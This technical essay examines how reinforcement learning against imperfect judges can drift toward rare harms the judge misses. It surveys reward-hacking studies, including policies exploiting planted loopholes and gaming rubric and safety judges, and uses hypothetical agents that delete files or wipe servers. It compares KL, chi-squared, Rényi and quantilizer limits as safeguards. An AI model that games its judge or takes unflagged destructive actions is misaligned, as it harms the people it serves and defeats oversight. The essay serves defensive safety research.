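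Developers may also encourage exploration, for example by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely actions more likely. If there are only two actions and one has a probability of one in a million, a temperature of 1.5 raises this to about one in 10,000. A run of 100,000 samples would then include the action about ten times. Fine-tuning data can also make unlikely actions more likely. In six runs, Lyu and colleagues planted loopholes in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and the policy exploited a loophole in every run.

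Harms that are individually rare can also be common as a group. If the judge misses a thousand kinds of harmful action, and each kind has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a sample, 100,000 samples will include about a hundred of these actions, mostly of different kinds.

Generalization may be the most important exception, because training can then make an action more likely without ever sampling it. Suppose the office agent deletes files without asking in 1% of its actions, and one in 10,000 of these deletions is catastrophic, so the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million per action. If the ordinary deletions score well, training might raise the share of actions that are deletions without asking to 50%. If the same fraction of them is still catastrophic, the probability of a catastrophe rises to one in 20,000, even if none occurred during training. A language model could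 easily generalize this way, because it doesn't have separate parameters for each action. It could also learn to distinguish the catastrophic deletions, but training doesn't reward it for doing so if the judge scores both kinds equally.

### Outliers in the training log

When Kwa and colleagues first presented their result on heavy-tailed scores, they wrote that it could be impossible to tell the failing policy from the base policy by watching its actions. A reader objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme actions to learn them, and that scores large enough to change the policy despite their rarity would be easy to spot as outliers. Kwa and colleagues called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They still worried that, under future training methods, an AI might learn to pursue the reward even in situations it never met in training, or learn from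 situations it simulates internally, which would leave developers no scores to inspect.

The objection is strong when scores have no upper limit, but a judge that grades from 0 to 10 gives a missed catastrophe the same 9 as good work. Suppose a log contains 76,800 actions, 5% of them score at least 9, and one of these 3,840 is catastrophic. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 3,840 has a 2.6% chance of reading the catastrophic one, and would still have to recognize a harm that the judge missed. As training succeeds, more actions score at least 9, and that chance falls.

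Training logs can still reveal recurring patterns. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases and explored whether an AI agent could detect from the training logs when a policy began to exploit those biases. This kind of monitoring suits frequent failures better than a single missed catastrophe, which creates no trend in the logs.

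### The overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of training against an imperfect score. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its preferences. As a policy moved away from the base policy, its gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. In their model, the true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and the score comes from M pairwise comparisons. With K for the KL divergence in nats and p for the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

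σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

More optimization therefore cannot raise this limit once K passes a certain point. With p = 1, that point is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew with the amount of data about as predicted. A curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well as the predicted √(ln M), so the exact shape remains uncertain. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train policies, so they did not test the sampling limit.

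Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward to errors that depend on value, rather than to heavy tails. A policy optimized for large errors may produce features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about, so that a policy could exploit those errors without getting worse.

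Such curves give limited information about missed harms. The gold model defines the true value, so a harm that it also misses cannot lower the curve. The curves also show averages, so a rare harm noticeably lowers them only if the gold model penalizes it very heavily.

### A phone agent trained by judges

More recent work trains agents against language-model judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 recorded attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on Android phones. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. In one run, the reward came from a rule-based program that checks the state of the phone. In each of the other three, it came from a different language model that judged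 the attempt from screenshots. All three models received the same instructions.

The rule-based program measured the final success rates, so the agent trained on its rewards had an advantage. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the benchmark's AndroidWorld tasks and the trained agent's success rates.

| Reward source | Judge accuracy | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, end of training |
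|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The last two judges, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, are equally accurate but make different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 approved an attempt, it was wrong 6.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for Qwen. False approvals reward failed attempts, so they should do more damage than false rejections. The agent trained with Qwen did 2.7 percentage points worse on the easy tasks and 1.5 points worse on all tasks than the one trained with GPT-5.2, but the two were tied by the end of training.

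Wang and colleagues call this comparison suggestive, and even that may overstate the evidence. The reported computing time is consistent with a single training run per reward source, and the three random seeds varied only the evaluation, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. The best checkpoint is also hard to identify without a reliable measure of success. A false approval in this experiment means that the agent failed its task, not that it harmed anyone. Each run included 4,800 attempts, so it had about a 0.5% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts.

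### Harms that the judge did not score

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A language model judged whether each answer met a list of criteria, and three stronger models checked its verdicts without affecting the reward. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, all three stronger models rejected a growing share of the newly credited medical criteria, from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

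Even with the better judge, the answers got worse in ways the criteria did not cover. Judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. False medical claims can do serious harm, but the study did not measure how severe the errors were.

In the closest test of drift into a judge's blind spot, Lee, Moon and colleagues (*Jev-as-a-Reward*, 2026) trained chatbots on prompts that included harmful requests. Jev, a commercial safety judge, estimated the probability that each response was harmful. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. During training, the researchers used a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, to measure how many harmful responses Jev confidently passed.

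When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that a response was harmless, these missed harms became rarer in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests. Harm that Jev caught usually fell faster, so missed harms made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When the reward was 1 for a harm probability below 50% and 0 otherwise, missed harms rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, though scores on a standard test of harmful compliance still improved in both.

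Different incentives may explain part of this. If a response's probability of harm falls from 30% to 10%, the first kind of reward rises by 0.2, but the second stays at 1. A consequence judge that either predicts a harm or leaves it out is more like the second kind.

The increase in missed harms is not firmly established. Two annotators checked responses only from runs with the probability reward. They rated just 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as harmful, and they often disagreed. When WildGuard, an open safety model, was the judge, measurements with one model showed no clear change in missed harms, while measurements with another showed a significant increase in one of two runs.

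*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes an experiment with agents on simulated tasks, such as freeing up space on an almost full disk. Plaut first trained four models to act safely, then trained them on helpfulness ratings that ignored safety. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. This is encouraging because the second stage did not penalize harm.

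The experiment uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of recorded attempts. The agent doesn't try new actions and discover which ones score well, so the experiment lacks the search that could lead it to harms the judge misses. The safety scale also runs only from 0 to 3 and treats losses of $1,000 or more as severe, so it can't distinguish a $1,000 loss from a company's bankruptcy.

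Training can produce seriously harmful behaviour. For example, the 2026 paper *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* studies how reinforcement learning in simulated conversations can lead models to encourage substance abuse. But no published experiment appears to have shown training drift toward severe harms that the judge failed to flag. Lee and colleagues came closest in their runs with the all-or-nothing reward, but they did not measure how severe the harmful text was. The lack of such a result is weak evidence against the drift, since the existing runs are short and do not measure rare, severe harms.

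### Retraining the judge

Developers can respond to drift by retraining the judge. They collect the policy's new actions, find out what those actions led to, and add the results to the judge's training data. When training makes an action more common, it also produces more data about that action. Retraining should work well for harms that are frequent, mild and quick to appear.

For other harms, good labels are hard to get. Using another model to label the actions may not help, because models often miss the same things. Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses, and two other safety models missed 15 and 16 of them. If the first model's mistakes had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about 3. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of ten human-labelled harmful responses that Jev had passed during training. A new version of Jev reduced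 the 30 misses to 29.

Fixing one known loophole may delay exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first loophole a policy had exploited, the policy found another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 training steps later. Corrections can also fail to generalize. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on self-improving agents, describes a judge that developers tuned until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small subset of cases. On the full set, it agreed on only 51.9%. A retrained judge therefore needs testing on cases that were not used to correct it.

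Detecting rare harms takes a great deal of data. If a harm occurs once in a million actions, developers would have to follow up about three million actions to be reasonably sure of observing it once. If they learn from real outcomes, they also get the first example only after the harm has happened. Experts could instead review actions before they are carried out, but the experts would have to foresee the harm that the judge missed.

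The delay between an action and the discovery of its harm adds a further problem. Suppose the office agent takes 1,000 actions a day and deletes old logs in 1% of them. By the time an auditor asks for the first set of logs eight months later, the agent has made about 2,400 such deletions. Someone then has to trace the failed audit back to the deletions. If the developers retrained the judge every month during that time, each round trained it to treat deleting old logs as harmless.

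## Constraints that limit rare actions better than KL

Retraining the judge corrects only known errors, while limiting how far the policy may move from the base policy also covers unknown ones. KL divergence is one way to measure that distance. Other measures increase much more when a rare action becomes common, and constraining some of them limits harm even when harm has a heavy tail.

### The price of making a rare action common

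Write w for the density ratio. KL divergence averages its logarithm over the optimized policy's actions, while the chi-squared divergence averages w itself and subtracts one:

χ² = E_π[w] − 1 = E_π₀[(w − 1)²].

If a policy raises the probability of one kind of action from p to q and keeps all other actions in the same proportions to each other, then χ² = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), which is about q²/p when p is much smaller than q. Developers could also cap w at K, so that no action becomes more than K times as likely as before.

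| Measure | From one in a million to one in a hundred | From one in a trillion to one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.08 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100 | 100 million |
| Largest density ratio | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Unlike KL divergence, the other two measures grow in proportion to how rare the action was.

The formula can also be rearranged to give the highest probability a rare action can reach under a given limit. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove that for any group of actions with base probability p, the new probability differs from p by at most √(χ² · p(1 − p)). If the base policy wipes a server once in a million actions, a χ² limit of 1 allows the new policy to do so about once in 1,000. A density-ratio cap of 10 is stricter, allowing at most once in 100,000.

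### What has to be known about harm

Suppose the optimized policy takes only actions that the base policy could also take. Its average harm is then a weighted average over the base policy's actions, E_π[H] = E_π₀[w · H]. If w never exceeds K,

E_π[H] ≤ K · E_π₀[H].

This requires only that the base policy's average harm is finite.

For the other measures, Hölder's inequality separates the ratio from the harm. For any s above 1,

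E_π₀[w · H] ≤ ( E_π₀[wˢ] )^(1/s) · ( E_π₀[H^(s/(s−1))] )^((s−1)/s).

The first factor depends only on how far the policy has moved. The Rényi divergence of order s expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, D_s = ln E_π₀[wˢ] / (s − 1). A limit on D_s therefore limits average harm if H^(s/(s−1)) has a finite average under the base policy.

At s = 2, E_π₀[w²] equals 1 + χ², so chi-squared needs a finite average of H². Subtracting the means before applying the inequality gives a slightly better version:

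E_π[H] − E_π₀[H] ≤ √( χ² · Var H ).

As s grows, D_s approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and the condition approaches the requirement that H have a finite mean. As s falls toward 1, D_s approaches the KL divergence, and the power of H that must have a finite average goes to infinity. No finite power is enough for KL, so the harm bound in the earlier section required a finite average of e^(kH).

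| Limit on | What must be finite under the base policy | Power-law exponents α for which it is |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | mean of H | above 1 |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 | mean of H^(4/3) | above 1.33 |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | mean of H² | above 2 |
| KL divergence | mean of e^(kH) for some positive k | none |

All the central estimates of the exponent for real losses in the earlier table were below 1.5. If an agent's harms followed such a power law with no upper limit, chi-squared would not limit average harm either. With the exponent of 1.47 found for blackouts, limiting it would take a divergence of order above 3.1. With the exponent of 0.55 for nuclear accidents, even the density-ratio cap would not guarantee a limit on average harm, because the base policy's average harm would already be infinite.

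A chi-squared limit fails much more slowly than a KL limit, though. In the worked example, where P(H > h) = h^−1.5, a policy with χ² of at most 1 can raise average harm by about 95 if it shifts probability toward harms above one million, and by about 950 if it shifts probability toward harms above ten billion. With only 0.08 nats of KL, average harm could reach 1.2 million.

Physical limits on harm make all the averages finite. If no harm in the example can exceed one million, the standard deviation of harm is about 55. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.08 then has an average harm of at most 18, and a policy with a density-ratio cap of 10 has an average of at most 30. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats could still have an average harm of 4,000.

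### Quantilizers and best-of-n

The simplest way to enforce a density-ratio cap is to choose at random from the base policy's best-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called an agent that does this a quantilizer. It ranks the base policy's actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from these in proportion to their base probabilities. Each remaining action becomes 1/q times as likely. An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

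Best-of-n has a similar cap, since it makes no action more than n times as likely as before. For best-of-100, the chi-squared divergence is at most about 49 and the KL divergence at most 3.6 nats.

A developer can also build an approximate quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the base policy and picking one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Each draw has at most a 1-in-100 chance of being picked, so no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under that policy.

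The table compares the methods on the earlier example, in which 0.1% of the base policy's actions are shortcuts with a true value of −1,000. Each method is set so that the average score is 0.535.

| Method | Shortcuts | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy (average score 0.50) | 0.1% | −0.5 |
| KL penalty | 2.8% | −27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 1.5% | −14 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1.0% | −9.5 |

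The quantilizer does the least damage at the same score, but it still does about 19 times as badly as the base policy. The judge gives shortcuts the highest score, so the quantilizer raises their probability by the full factor of 10 that its cap allows. A cap limits this kind of drift but does not reverse it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states Taylor's guarantee formally. If the judge never underrates an action and its average error under the base policy is at most k, then the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. In the shortcut example, k is about 1.0 and q is 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.535 − 10.01 ≈ −9.5, which equals the value in the table. Taylor also proved that if another policy makes an action 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, it does no better than the quantilizer's guarantee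 under some judge errors consistent with the same k.

The condition that the judge never underrates actions matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a judge overrates one in a thousand actions by 1,000 points and underrates another one in a thousand by the same amount. Its average error is zero, yet a quantilizer will favour the overrated actions and discard the underrated ones. Carey proves that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base policy comes with any guarantee. Developers would have to limit the average of the positive errors separately, and harms the judge misses increase that average.

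Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, with human play as the base policy. In all three, an agent trained to maximize a flawed score got a high score but a poor true result, and the quantilizers achieved better true results. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee applies to exact sampling from the top fraction, whereas Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that approximated it from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games.

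### Caps over many steps

A cap on each action can give weak protection over a long task. If a disaster takes three steps, each of which the base policy takes one time in a hundred, a cap that lets each step become ten times as likely can let the probability of the whole sequence rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* describes an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, where correlations between days can multiply the harm. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

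Sampling and ranking complete plans avoids this, because the cap then applies to the whole plan. For agents that must react to events, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps. It assumes an unknown cost whose average under the base policy is at most 1, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time. This is promising for small problems, but a computer has far too many possible states to list.

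### Choosing the cap from data

Taylor's guarantee leaves the developer to decide how large a cap is acceptable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose it from the base policy's record. They start with a base policy known to be safe enough and an optimized policy that nobody has tested. For a cap K, the new policy gives each action a probability proportional to

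min( π(a), K · π₀(a) ).

As K grows, the mixture moves from nearly the base policy to nearly the optimized one. To sample from it, the agent draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability min(1, K/w). If it rejects the action, it draws again. Normalizing the probabilities raises the cap from K to K divided by the share of drawn actions the agent accepts.

The method finds K by first reweighting losses observed under the base policy by how much more likely each action would become. It adds an allowance for the largest possible loss, then raises K step by step until the estimated risk exceeds the developer's tolerance. The average loss stays within the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much the chosen K would change if one observation were different.

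In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. The method could hold that share near a chosen level, and moderate control even slightly improved the sequences, probably because fewer trials were wasted.

For severe harms, the main obstacle is the allowance for the largest loss. With equal weights, this allowance is the largest possible loss divided by one more than the number of observations. If a harm can reach one million and the tolerance is 10, the developer needs about 100,000 observed actions before the method permits anything, even if none of them caused harm. A higher K gives some observations more weight and requires more data. The observed losses must also be accurate, but a harm that appears eight months later, like the failed audit, would be recorded as zero.

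### When the score correlates with true value

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee for true value instead of harm. It calls a score a correlated proxy if the score's correlation r with true value is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. A policy optimized for such a score is reward hacking if its true value is lower than the base policy's. The office agent's policy is therefore reward hacking if its average true value falls below the starting level, but not if it stays at that level.

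The guarantee follows from the definition of correlation. Rescale score and true value to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The score is then r times the true value plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true value. Optimization can raise the average of this remainder by at most √χ². If the average score has risen by g, the average true value must therefore have risen by at least

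( g − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ) / r.

With r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and g = 0.8, this is 0.40 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximize the score minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

A sample that misses a rare harm can greatly overstate the correlation. In the shortcut example, the score equals the true value for every action except the shortcut. A sample of 1,000 base-policy actions has a 37% chance of containing no shortcut, in which case the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. The true correlation is negative, so the score is not a correlated proxy and the guarantee doesn't apply. If harms have infinite variance, the correlation is undefined.

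### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, rather than how they act in each situation, as the usual KL penalty does.

A simulation of diabetes treatment illustrates the difference. The agent's score included the cost of insulin, so the agent learned to give slightly less each time. Each dose stayed close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose left the healthy range. Similarly, an office agent could empty an archive by deleting slightly more old files than usual each day, while acting almost normally on any given day. There is a proof that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true value over many steps. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

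They tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment, a chatbot and a small grid world. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
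| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | equivalent | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | equivalent | 9.17 |

In the diabetes simulation, nearly all the improvement came from comparing situations, and the choice of divergence hardly mattered. In the grid world, the best result required both comparing situations and using chi-squared instead of KL. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between the KL runs.

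The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward of the resulting policy, which a developer with an imperfect judge cannot observe. An unpenalized policy also fails conspicuously in these environments, for example by blocking a highway on-ramp so that highway traffic moves faster. The results therefore provide little evidence about harms that occur once in a million actions.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

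In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and Zheng looked for the policy that does best if the true reward is the worst one consistent with a given correlation. For a fixed policy, they solved for this worst reward. Apart from an adjustment for the score, it is lowest where the density ratio is highest, as if the harm were wherever the policy has moved furthest from the base.

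Using the same rescaled units, they prove that the true value rises by at least

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² ).

With the earlier numbers, this guarantees 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.40. The improvement comes from subtracting g², because the part of the policy's movement that raises the score cannot also raise the uncorrelated remainder.

Policies trained on this objective did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under the worst-case reward, which the training optimized, and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It lost much of its advantage when the evaluation included features missing from training. For a consequence judge, the missing feature would be the harm the judge fails to flag.

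Nobody can calculate exactly how often a policy reaches each situation in a complex environment, so both methods estimate the density ratio instead. They do this by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' situations apart. According to the follow-up, the discriminator in the original experiments received too little training and underestimated some large ratios, so the policies could visit situations that the base policy rarely or never reached. Training the discriminator more reduced these visits and improved worst-case results.

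The correlation still places no restriction on the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, so the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues left such cases out of their worst-case averages and reported separately how often they occurred. The discriminator found no such cases in the pandemic and diabetes simulations, but the researchers caution that it may have failed to recognize them.

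### Rényi penalties and heavy-tailed scores

Zhang and colleagues work out what the best policy looks like under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order s. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring actions, the policy multiplies each base probability by a number proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(s−1)) if the score U is above a threshold t, and by 0 otherwise.

A KL penalty uses e^(U/β) instead. If t = 0 and two actions score 1,000 and 10, a KL penalty with β = 10 raises the first action's probability relative to the second's by a factor of about 10⁴³. At order 2 the factor is 100, and at order 5 it is 3.2. As the order grows, the factor approaches 1, and the policy becomes a quantilizer, which multiplies the probability of every action above the threshold by the same amount. The threshold removes only low-scoring actions, so the protection against extreme scores comes from the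 multiplier growing more slowly above it.

They also prove that a fixed limit on the divergence bounds the rise in the average score, assuming that the chance of a score further than x from the mean falls at least as fast as e^(−(x/C)^θ) for some positive C and θ. This assumption allows some heavy tails, those with θ below 1, but excludes power laws and lognormal distributions, which fit many of the real losses. The inequalities above cover some of these excluded distributions. For example, the insurer's premiums followed a power law with an exponent of 3, so they have a finite variance, and a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average premium by at most $866. The policy that raised it by $15,000 with 0.15 nats of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

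This theorem limits how much the score can inflate. It contains no term for true value, so it doesn't limit harm that leaves the score unchanged. The theorem adds little for a judge that grades from 0 to 10, because that score is already bounded. Applying it to harm would require harm to have the kind of tail the theorem assumes for the score, and a power law doesn't have that kind of tail.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model whose scores they had raised to powers of up to 10. They evaluated the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. With a KL penalty and heavy-tailed scores, the small model's reward kept rising, while the stronger model's reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's reward generally rose and then levelled off.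 Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power produced the same pattern. In a separate test, in which the policy learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, Rényi penalties again kept the two rewards better aligned.

The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties. The researchers used a penalty coefficient of 1 for every order, but Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a higher order also means a stronger penalty. A larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse under KL.

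### The costs of stricter limits

A limit on density ratios restricts rare good actions as much as rare bad ones. If the base policy finds an excellent solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with a cap of 10 finds it once in 100,000. How much this matters depends on how rare the good actions are. When scores are Gaussian, the top 10% of actions average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1 in 10,000 average 4.0. Loosening the cap from 10 to 10,000 slightly more than doubles the gain in score, but increases the worst-case harm a thousandfold. Mild optimization is a good tradeoff in that case, but not when the task requires something the base policy almost never does.

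Density ratios can also be large for harmless reasons. A policy that makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than before has a density ratio of about 14,000 for the whole text, even if only its writing style has changed. A cap of 10 would rule this text out. Measuring the ratio for the resulting action would be fairer, but the developer would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to that action.

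Chi-squared is hard to estimate from samples because a few large ratios dominate it. If a policy wipes a server once in a hundred actions and the base policy does so once in a million, nearly all of the chi-squared divergence of 100 comes from the wipes. A sample of 100 actions from the policy contains no wipes 37% of the time, and the estimate is then about zero. A cap that the agent checks before each action, as in the method of Prinster and colleagues, avoids this problem because it requires only the proposed action's probabilities under the policy and the base policy.

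None of these limits removes harm that the base policy already does. Wachi and colleagues studied this with a chatbot whose responses passed through a safety filter, which missed some unsafe ones, before a reward model chose among those that remained. For 714 adversarial prompts, choosing the best of 256 responses raised the share of unsafe selections from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model. With a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8%, but a rule with a chi-squared penalty reduced it only to 8.7%. The penalty keeps the selection close to the distribution of filtered responses, so it also limits how much a reward model can reduce unsafe selections.

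The same applies to rare catastrophes. Suppose the office agent takes ten million actions a year and its base policy wipes a server once in a million actions. An exact copy of the base policy would wipe ten servers a year, and a density-ratio cap of 10 would allow up to a hundred. To get below ten, the developers would need a judge that recognizes the danger, a safer base policy, or an agent without permission to wipe servers.
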